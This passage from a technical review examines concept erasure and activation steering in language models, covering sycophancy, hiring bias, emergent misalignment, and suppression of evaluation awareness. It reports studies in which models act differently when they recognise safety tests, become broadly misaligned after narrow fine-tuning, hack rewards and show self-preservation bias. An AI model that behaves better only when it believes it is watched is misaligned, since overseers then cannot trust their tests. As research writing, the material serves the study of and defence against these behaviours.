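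A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, avoids some of this problem. The unedited model often endorsed misinformation on these questions. The direction for sycophantic agreement affected that behavior 4.5 times as much as it affected the other behaviors, and the direction for genuine agreement affected its own target 2.9 times as much. Both results would be hard to explain with a single agreement direction.

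Baez and colleagues divide sycophancy by subject. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then gives in. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and then adopts the user's view. The researchers trained a probe on each kind and tested each probe on both. The workshop paper covers two models, with 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each kind per model.

| AUROC | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
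|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual examples | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion examples | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion examples | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual examples | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. By the formula used earlier for kinds of refusal, deleting the factual direction would leave 54 percent of the gap between class means for opinion sycophancy in Gemma and 99 percent in Llama. Even in Gemma, where the two kinds look nearly the same, an editor would have to delete both directions to guard both labels.

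In Llama, steering with two separate vectors lowered factual sycophancy to 9 percent and opinion sycophancy to 7 percent, compared with 11 and 14 percent for one combined vector. Two vectors were likely to do at least somewhat better, because two adjustable strengths offer more settings to choose from than one.

### Scale, position and labels

The null result from Aamir and Bin Adil may not contradict the high probe scores in the other experiments, which used larger models, different token positions and different labels.

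| Experiment | Parameters | Position of the activation | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aamir and Bin Adil | 1–1.5 billion | Before the second answer | Giving in or holding firm on the same question | 0.55–0.58 |
| Buchan | 8 billion | Before the reply | Agreeing or disagreeing with a stated view | 0.81 |
| Baez and colleagues | 8 and 12 billion | After the second answer | Giving in or holding firm | 0.91–0.98 |
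| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 30 billion | After the answer | Agreeing with a wrong claim or a correct one | Over 0.97 |

The most important difference is probably the position at which the probe is applied. Once the model has written "You're right, my apologies", a probe can detect that it gave in without measuring anything that caused it to do so. The near-perfect probe in Gemma-3-4B may have had this advantage. Genadi and colleagues illustrate their data with two conversations that are identical until the model's second answer, so a probe could separate them only by using that answer. A direction found after the reply can still be useful for steering, but a high probe score at that point does not show that the model linearly represented a plan to give in before it replied.

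Results also depend on how examples are labeled. Buchan's probe was scored before the model replied, on topics left out of the fitting data, so its score is evidence of a linear signal at that point. But many of the views the model rejected were plainly false, so the probe may partly have measured plausibility. Aamir and Bin Adil removed that clue by comparing replies to the same question. When they checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the reply, they missed many reversals, since "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". The measured rate of reversals rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when another language model judged the final answer.

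Model size may also contribute, because larger LLaMA-2 models had more general truth directions. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Genadi and colleagues steered a model with only 3 billion parameters. A direct test would apply the cross-validated procedure to larger models, using activations from both before and after the second answer.

### Removing a direction instead of adding one

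The steering experiments by Li, Buchan, Genadi, Baez and their colleagues all add vectors, so none of them tests erasure. Avitan and colleagues did erase a sycophancy label with MANCE, but tested the result only with probes.

Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the directions for one behavior and checked whether their original directions could still detect the others. They mostly could, though the two kinds of agreement overlapped somewhat in early layers. When the researchers deleted a behavior's own directions, detection fell to chance, but this is almost automatic because every example scores zero along a deleted direction. They did not train new probes on the edited activations. In a second test, they projected out the directions for two of the behaviors and could still steer the third. This supports their claim that the behaviors are separable, but it does not show that deleting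 a sycophancy direction makes a model less sycophantic.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote system prompts that made Gemma 2 agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each motive, they subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt from the activation under the sycophantic prompt and found the main directions of the difference. Adding eight such directions to the neutral model reproduced 98 percent of the change in behavior for approval-seeking, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. But projecting the same directions out of the sycophantic model had less than 7 percent of the effect of setting the whole activation to zero, after they subtracted the effect of deleting random directions.

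Jain and colleagues infer that the model stores redundant copies of the information. This is plausible, but they edited only the last token at one layer and left the system prompt in place, so attention in later layers could bring the same information back. Concept scrubbing is meant to prevent this. They also measured changes in next-token prediction, not whether the full reply was still sycophantic, and they compared their edit with setting a whole activation to zero, which is very destructive.

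Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, replaced a component instead of deleting it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same question with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be, producing activations x⁺ and x⁻. With v a sycophancy direction of length 1, the edit is

x_new = x⁺ + (v·(x⁻ − x⁺))v

This replacement gives the sycophantic run the component along v that it would have had under the other instruction. On 64 questions, the replacement at layer 20 removed 30 percent of the instruction's effect on the model's preference between a sycophantic and a normal answer. Replacing everything except that component removed 49 percent, and replacing the whole activation removed 81 percent. Yet steering along v lowered a sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. A direction can therefore control a behavior even when it accounts for less than half of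 how the model normally produces it.

Refusal looked much simpler than sycophancy in the same model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the connections that contribute most to the refusal direction, then restored only the component along that direction, which recovered 94 percent of the lost refusal signal. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two behaviors, because they chose those connections for their effect on that component, whereas the sycophancy test started from everything that changed with the instruction.

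## 2025–2026: Erasure in hiring decisions, fine-tuning and safety tests

Researchers can test a model for hiring bias by putting two different names on the same résumé and checking whether its decision changes. Unlike sycophancy research, this doesn't require them to decide first what counts as giving in. Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran such tests on current language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, and edited race and gender directions to close the gaps they found. Other researchers edit activations during training to control what a model learns, or during safety tests to see how it behaves when it does not recognize the test.

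### Interview decisions

Karvonen and Marks asked each model whether to interview a candidate for a job in information technology. They used 111 real résumés and varied only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with otherwise identical résumés.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity. With simple prompts the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in four open models were about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, the job's possible locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page to the prompts. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash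 developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The gap disappeared when the commercial models were asked to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10 percent of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name did.

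Karvonen and Marks conclude that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably, but part of the explanation may be simpler. With the simple prompts, the open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, which left few borderline cases where a small preference could change the decision. In the realistic setting, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 percent. If a name changes the log-odds of an interview by a small fixed amount, the gap is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the interview rate. That product rises from 0.11 to 0.24, so the same preference would produce a gap about twice as large. The measured gap grew more than fivefold, so the lower acceptance rate cannot explain all of the increase. Still, a small gap is weak evidence of fairness when nearly every candidate is accepted.

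### Editing race and gender

Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. For each direction, they subtracted one group's mean activation from the other's, divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1. They then applied affine concept editing at every layer and token, setting the component along each direction to the midpoint between the two group means.

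Because the edit divides the difference in means by the standard deviations, it generally does not achieve linear guardedness. An orthogonal projection removes the whole difference only if it deletes exactly that direction, and the division changes the direction. Suppose the difference is (1, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Then u points along (3, 1), and 45 percent of the gap between the means survives. LEACE avoids this by undoing its whitening after the projection. A new linear probe might therefore still detect race in the edited activations, so the edit has to be judged by the decisions it produces.

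In the four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but listed an alumni group from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The directions came from other prompts and other signals of race, so they apparently capture something more general than the names.

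The table shows the drop in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the change in the average interview rate in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU, before | After | Interview rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

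Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit probably also made the model more likely to offer interviews in general, since its average interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favored group would have increased the average by about half the race gap plus half the gender gap. The largest gaps they report, averaged over the four instructions, are 12 points (single instructions produced gaps of up to 15), so that increase would be at most about 12 points. With the simple prompts, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

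In preliminary tests, setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large. In the refusal experiments, directional ablation had broken a recurrent network's output in much the same way.

The test also suits erasure because every résumé appears with each kind of name, which makes race and gender unrelated to qualifications. Among real applicants they may be related, and the edit could then remove information about qualifications too. The experiment measures equal treatment but not the quality of the decisions, because there is no record of who would have been good at the job.

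### Projecting directions out during fine-tuning

The hiring edit has to run every time the model does. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed using a projection only during fine-tuning, so that a model learns a narrow task without picking up unwanted habits along with it. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. Find directions linked to the unwanted behavior, using principal components or a sparse autoencoder.
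2. Project those directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning.
3. Remove the projection and use the fine-tuned model normally.

A two-layer linear model studied by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, helps explain why the effect might last after the projection is gone. An encoder W produces an activation, a projection P deletes the unwanted directions, and an output layer w makes a prediction:

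ŷ = wᵀPWx

If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to ŷ, gradient descent changes the encoder at the rate

dW/dt = −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

Every column of this update is a multiple of Pw, which has no component along the deleted directions. Training therefore cannot change the encoder's output along those directions. When the trainer removes the projection, those components are the same as before fine-tuning.

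The main test for concept ablation fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known example. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehavior disappeared.

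In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that concept ablation fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

Nadaf ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore reflected the description of the speaker. The resulting subspaces overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects.

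Projecting this subspace out during fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. These results are good evidence that the subspace affects misalignment. But the projection also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also give no misaligned answers, so the experiment does not show that projection can prevent side effects while preserving the intended learning. The experiment also covered only one model.

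Applying the same projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations made no difference (26.6 percent misaligned answers, compared with 26.7 percent). Restricting how the weights change is apparently not enough if later layers can still read the subspace during training.

### How training gets around a projection

The linear model also predicts a way around the projection. Let x_u be an unwanted input feature that helps predict the target, and W_u the column of the encoder that reads it. Then

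dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δx_u]

If deleting the feature increases the loss, E[δx_u] is not zero, so the encoder begins representing the feature along Pw, a direction that the projection keeps and the output layer already uses. For example, if P deletes the first of two coordinates and w = (1, 1), then Pw = (0, 1), and the unwanted feature starts to appear in the second coordinate.

Fel and colleagues found that refitting the projection every 20 steps or less often did not solve this problem in a small nonlinear network. Between refits, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the unwanted feature, and the rebuilt direction also contained useful features. Removing that direction lowered accuracy to about 50 percent, whereas the best possible accuracy was 65.2 percent without the unwanted feature and 80.6 percent with it.

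When Fel and colleagues refitted the linear erasure at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could explain almost none of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99 percent. Accuracy was 80 percent even after another projection, so the network was still using the feature. Most of the new encoding was roughly a product of the unwanted feature and a useful one, like the x₁x₂ pattern in the four-point example. Belrose and colleagues had left open whether training against repeated linear erasure would produce nonlinear encodings. It did in this small network, though the experiment used only one random seed.

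They saw something similar in DINOv2, an image model that they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photos, the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could classify the background rather than the bird. They applied LEACE in the middle of the network during training. At the edited layer, a newly trained linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored over 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

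The evidence from language models is less direct. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes a chosen set of sparse-autoencoder features during fine-tuning instead of projecting them out. This suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but it returned with longer training. A new search then found other features that could steer the model toward misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. The model may have re-encoded the behavior in other features, or the first set may have been incomplete from the start. Concept ablation fine-tuning could have the same weakness on long runs.

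A model can also pass the usual tests without having lost the behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with a coding-related system prompt it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. The experiment did not use projection, but tests that omit such prompts could also make a projection look more successful than it is.

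### Limiting use instead of deleting information

Fel and colleagues also tried to stop a model from using a concept without hiding the concept. They worked with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which becomes more sycophantic when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1 percent of the pairs, and filtering the data barely helped.

They therefore added a penalty to the training loss. If s(x) is the model's preference score for an activation x and v is a sycophancy direction, the penalty is the average of

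[(∇s(x)·v)(x·v)]²

The first factor measures how strongly the score responds to a change along v, and the second is the activation's component along v. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, as intended, and the model kept most of the gains on other benchmarks. The penalty completely failed to achieve linear guardedness, because a new linear probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly. Even the original direction's AUROC for detecting it fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

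### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a related tool called persona vectors. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate the vector for an "evil" persona, which is another difference in means. The model answers the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt, and the vector is its average activation over the evil replies minus its average over the helpful ones. A developer can subtract the vector when the model runs, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

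Adding the unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of it the model learns, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the training data reward a shift of 2 along the trait direction. If the developer adds a vector that supplies 1, the model has to learn only the other 1, which is what remains when the vector is removed. Subtracting 1 during training would make the model learn a shift of 3. Projecting the direction out would remove the reward for learning any shift along it. The subtraction case may explain why, in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, steering a model away from a misaligned persona while it trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 percent. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt instead suggest that the persona was only one part of what the model learned from these data.

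Preventative steering has side effects. Kaczér and colleagues found that it prevented emergent misalignment well in supervised fine-tuning but interfered with narrow learning, and in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning the task. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy and added the matching vector at various strengths. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, but refusals changed much more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, while 77.3 percent of the targeted trait remained on the study's scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sycophancy vector raised the success rate slightly, from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single run,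 so the small increase may be noise, but the large decrease probably isn't.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has disrupted some tests. The card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, omits the full results of three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model often stated that it was being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of another frontier model for the same reason.

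Developers have responded by editing the activations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes an experiment from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The researchers found sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations, which became active more often as post-training went on. They steered the model along these features and along directions derived from contrasting statements, such as one that a scenario is fictional and one that it is real. This made the model mention being tested less often and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, puts the increase at 0 to 8 percent and describes the edit as subtracting a vector. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has since also studied suppressing unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos.

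Subtracting a fixed vector usually erases nothing, because it moves every activation by the same amount. In a safety test, however, the tester knows that every prompt is a test and can shift only the test activations. Let s be the mean activation on tests minus the mean in ordinary use. Subtracting s from the test activations makes the two means equal, so no linear probe could tell the two sets apart better than a constant guess. A projection applied to both sets would also make the means equal, but the shared value might make the model treat every conversation as a test. Subtracting s avoids this. The argument requires s to be computed from tests and realistic use, though, and a contrast between fictional and real scenarios may give a different direction.

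The increase in misaligned responses has at least two possible explanations. The model may have behaved well because it recognized the test, or the edit may have weakened something else that made it careful. The second is plausible because, as Hua notes, the features related to evaluation included one for "AI safety". Comparing the edit with random vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance that large has the same effect, but not whether this vector also encodes caution. A tester could check that by applying the same edit during realistic conversations that the model does not take for tests. If misbehavior rises there too, the edit does more than suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

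*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids some of this uncertainty by training a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in ordinary use. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were in ordinary use. Type hints have little to do with caution, so a general loss of caution is unlikely to explain the change. But the researchers trained the model to make this distinction, and a model that learned to make it on its own might represent it differently.

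Results from other models are mixed. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks. But when harmful tasks were framed as hypothetical, steering toward awareness increased compliance, perhaps because complying in a test is less likely to cause real harm. Suppressing awareness on these tasks would make a model look safer.

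*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of two models. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppression hardly changed the bias score, while steering toward awareness lowered it from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Before steering, words that suggest awareness appeared in only 0.8 percent of this model's reasoning, so there may have been very little awareness to suppress.

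## What the guarantee promises when the target is a behavior

The proof behind linear erasure has four premises: a label Z that the edit does not change, one distribution of activations and labels, one edited vector, and a linear function that predicts Z from that vector. All four can hold for gender in a stored collection of biographies, but each fails in some way for a behavior of a language model.

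### A label that the edit does not change

Editing a biography's vector does not change whom the biography describes. A label for a behavior describes the model's reply, which depends on the edited activation. Write b(x) = 1 if the model refuses when its activation is x, and b(x) = 0 if it answers. An editor who fits an edit r to these labels achieves

Cov(r(X), b(X)) = 0

This concerns the refusals of the unedited model. The refusals that matter now are b(r(X)), which do not appear in the theorem.

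Researchers can avoid the problem by labeling prompts as harmful or harmless. That label stays fixed, but it no longer describes the behavior.

Guardedness also concerns differences between examples, whereas someone editing a model to stop a behavior cares how often it occurs. As the refusal edits showed, a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing can have the same guarantee. Relabeling the prompts by the edited model's replies would not help, because in either case all the labels would be the same. The formal definition in *LEACE* excludes such cases because it requires every label to have a positive probability.

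### One distribution

The owner of a stored collection can fit the edit to the same vectors that a classifier will use. The guarantee also holds after some changes to the collection. If the share of women rises from 30 to 50 percent but each group's average vector stays the same, the edit still makes the class means equal.

Researchers fit an edit to a chat model on one set of prompts, but users write different ones. Even if the fitted direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the direction that separates the users' prompts, erasing it would still leave 44 percent of the gap between class means, by the formula used earlier for kinds of refusal. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* left open what guardedness on a finite dataset guarantees. He and colleagues' estimate of leakage helps, but it covers new examples from the same distribution, not new kinds of prompts.

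The edit also changes the distribution of activations, because one changed word in a reply affects the activations for every later word. After a few sentences that the unedited model would not have written, the activations may be unlike any in the fitting data.

### One vector and a linear reader

A classifier that sorts stored biographies receives one vector per person. A language model's later layers receive the edited activation and the activations at other token positions, and the text written so far is available again at every new token. Even a perfect edit of one activation leaves these other sources of information intact.

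The theorem covers any linear predictor fitted after the edit. Someone training a classifier on stored vectors can choose a linear one, so the theorem can apply directly. In a language model, however, the rest of the network processes the edited vectors, and it is nonlinear and already trained. It may therefore use more or less of the remaining information than a new linear probe could.

| Premise | Gender in stored vectors | A behavior of a language model |
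|---|---|---|
| The label does not change | It exists before the edit | A label for the reply changes with the edit, and a label for the prompt does not describe the behavior |
| One distribution | The stored collection | Users write different prompts, and edited replies change the text that follows |
| One edited vector | The classifier receives nothing else | Other positions, later layers and the written text can supply the concept again |
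| A linear reader | The person training the classifier can choose one | The rest of the network is nonlinear and already trained |

### A network that keeps the behavior after erasure

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues use a two-line toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) to show how a network can make up for a deletion. A small variation on that model shows that guardedness is not enough to stop a behavior.

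Let u be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The activation x at one position equals u, and another position has a second copy of u. The network computes

y = x + f(x, u), where f(x, u) = u − x

and refuses when y is positive. Normally x = u, so f is 0 and seems to do nothing. If an editor sets x to 0 for every prompt, x becomes a constant, and no predictor of any kind can learn anything from it. But f now equals u, so y still equals u, and the network refuses exactly the same requests as before.

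Unlike in the four-point example, the edited vector here contains no information about the concept, even in nonlinear form, so applying a nonlinear erasure method such as Obliviator or MANCE at the same position would not help.

### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's original answer.

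In their examples, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than it had before the deletion. Late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. For deletions in the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. This happened even though the model's developers had not used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

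The 70 percent figure does not apply directly to concept erasure, because McGrath and colleagues deleted the output of whole layers and left open whether networks also compensate for the loss of individual features.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. In several model families, the rest of the model compensated for the missing head, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without it.

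They attribute possibly 30 percent of the compensation to normalization. Deleting a head's output usually makes the final activation smaller. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the deletion, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, deleting the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Directional ablation can have the same side effect because it usually shortens the activation.

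### Reaction or fixed gain

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensation known as "self-repair" was there all along, although the name suggests that a later component reacts to the damage. In the toy network, the function u − x opposes x with a gain of −1 whether or not anyone deletes x. In the original toy model by McGrath and colleagues, f is instead a switch that is 0 when x = u and jumps to u otherwise. Both versions give the same result when an editor deletes x, but when an editor halves x, y stays at u with the fixed gain and rises to 1.5u with the switch.

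Ahmad and colleagues ran a graded test of this kind on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether statements were true, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer. They fitted the contribution as a straight line:

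E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the neuron is midway between its values for the two statements, and −1 when it has its value for the other statement. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation in the contributions at ½ and −½, depending on the model. A switch would have produced a jump, so the evidence favors a fixed gain in this task.

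Self-repair may not always work this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because these directions promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda had studied a much wider range of text and concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

The λ scale also helps explain why edits with the same linear guarantee can affect a model differently. If a component is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, setting it to v gives

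λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

In the invented refusal example, directional ablation moves the average components of 6 and 5 to 0, so λ is −11 for the harmful prompts and 11 for the harmless ones. These values are far outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines, which is consistent with the garbled output from the recurrent network. Setting the component to the midpoint, 5.5, instead gives λ = 0 for both groups of prompts.

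Later layers also partly cancel earlier ones in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2. They then approximated a layer as a linear function near its usual input. Along many of the previous layer's strongest directions, the approximation had a gain near −1, which cancels a small change almost completely. Along others, it amplified the change.

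Deleting or adding a component has no lasting effect if the next layer cancels that component. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering sometimes requires very large additions. They did not test directions for refusal or sycophancy, so it is unknown whether the next layer cancels or amplifies them.

### Recovery through the written text

An edit can also stop affecting a model's output partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while adding a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic. In one example, they steered Llama 3.3 70B toward body positions while it explained probability. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering continued.

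The 70-billion-parameter model recovered in this way in 3.8 percent of its replies, and each of the four smaller models in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. The method counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed replies in which the model drifted back to the topic without comment.

The text already written is part of the explanation. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases. The model can therefore notice the mismatch by reading its own words, which an edit to its activations does not remove. But an on-topic opening of the same length explained only about half of the improvement after a restart, so something else also helped the steered model stay on topic.

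The experiment added irrelevant features and did not erase anything. A model may be less likely to recover from an edit that makes it agree less or refuse less, because the resulting text can still answer the question. The experiment still shows that researchers should read whole replies, since a test that stops after the first few words would miss a later recovery.

### A network that loses the behavior without erasure

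Guardedness is not necessary for stopping a behavior either. Let c be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose a network refuses whenever the unit

ReLU(c − ½)

has a positive output. The unit gives ½ for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. An editor now subtracts 1 from c on every prompt. The values become 0 and −1, the unit outputs 0 for both, and the network refuses nothing. A linear probe with its threshold at −½ can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones without error.

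Fel and colleagues report a similar separation in a language model. They trained it using reinforcement learning with a penalty on an internal signal for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The penalty suppressed reward hacking and preserved honest performance. In some versions, the original probe became much worse at detecting the concept, but a newly fitted linear probe could still detect it.

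For some targets, guardedness would even be undesirable. Fel and colleagues distinguish between relying on a concept and expressing it. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to rely on recognizing harm while expressing none in its reply. Successfully erasing harmfulness to prevent harmful replies might remove the information the model needs to refuse.

### The case for linear erasure

The best theoretical defense is that the later layers may respond almost linearly to the activations they normally receive. Suppose g(x) is the log-odds of a refusal, and that for every edited activation it differs from some linear function by at most ε. After erasure, the linear part has the same average in both classes, so

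| E[g(r(X)) | Z = 1] − E[g(r(X)) | Z = 0] | ≤ 2ε

The linear guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the network becomes less linear. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found are some evidence that ε can be small for parts of a network. But the inequality does not account for information from other token positions, and it limits only the difference between the classes, not how often the model refuses.

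A simpler, practical defense is that a measured change in behavior is evidence whether or not a theorem predicts it. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the gaps in interview rates with an edit that generally does not achieve linear guardedness. People who want fair hiring decisions have more reason to care about those gaps than about whether a linear probe succeeds. Experiments can also detect effects that come from the nonlinear layers.

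This is a good reason to use linear edits, but it means trusting them because of the experiment rather than the proof. The conclusion then covers only the prompts and behaviors the researchers tested. A successful experiment also does not show how the edit worked.

### Misleading success

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how an edit can produce the expected change in output through a direction that the model does not normally use. They studied activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction v with the corresponding component from another prompt.

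Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later layer reads it. The second determines the output but is 0 for both prompts. Let v be the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. Prompt B starts at (−1, 0), and patching in A's component along v moves it to (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1 because v combines a coordinate that differs between the prompts with one that affects the output. This makes v look like the direction the model uses, even though neither coordinate explains any difference in the model's behavior on the two prompts.

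Deleting the same direction would be misleading. Projecting v out moves A from (1, 0) to (½, −½) and B from (−1, 0) to (−½, ½). The outputs, which were equal before the deletion, now differ.

Makelov and colleagues found an example of this illusion in a task where a language model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Gradient descent found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to represent the position of the names, though earlier work had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. They argue that MLP layers are especially prone to the problem because their internal activations have many directions that the output matrix ignores. They consider the residual stream less prone to it, and found a direction there that passed further checks.

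One objection is that the direction may be part of a real mechanism whose effects usually cancel. In the example, the output equals the component along (1, 1)/√2 minus the component along (1, −1)/√2, divided by √2. The two components are equal for both prompts, so they cancel. The algebra is consistent with both descriptions, but Makelov and colleagues consider the canceling mechanism implausible in practice, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network would have to contain a canceling pair.

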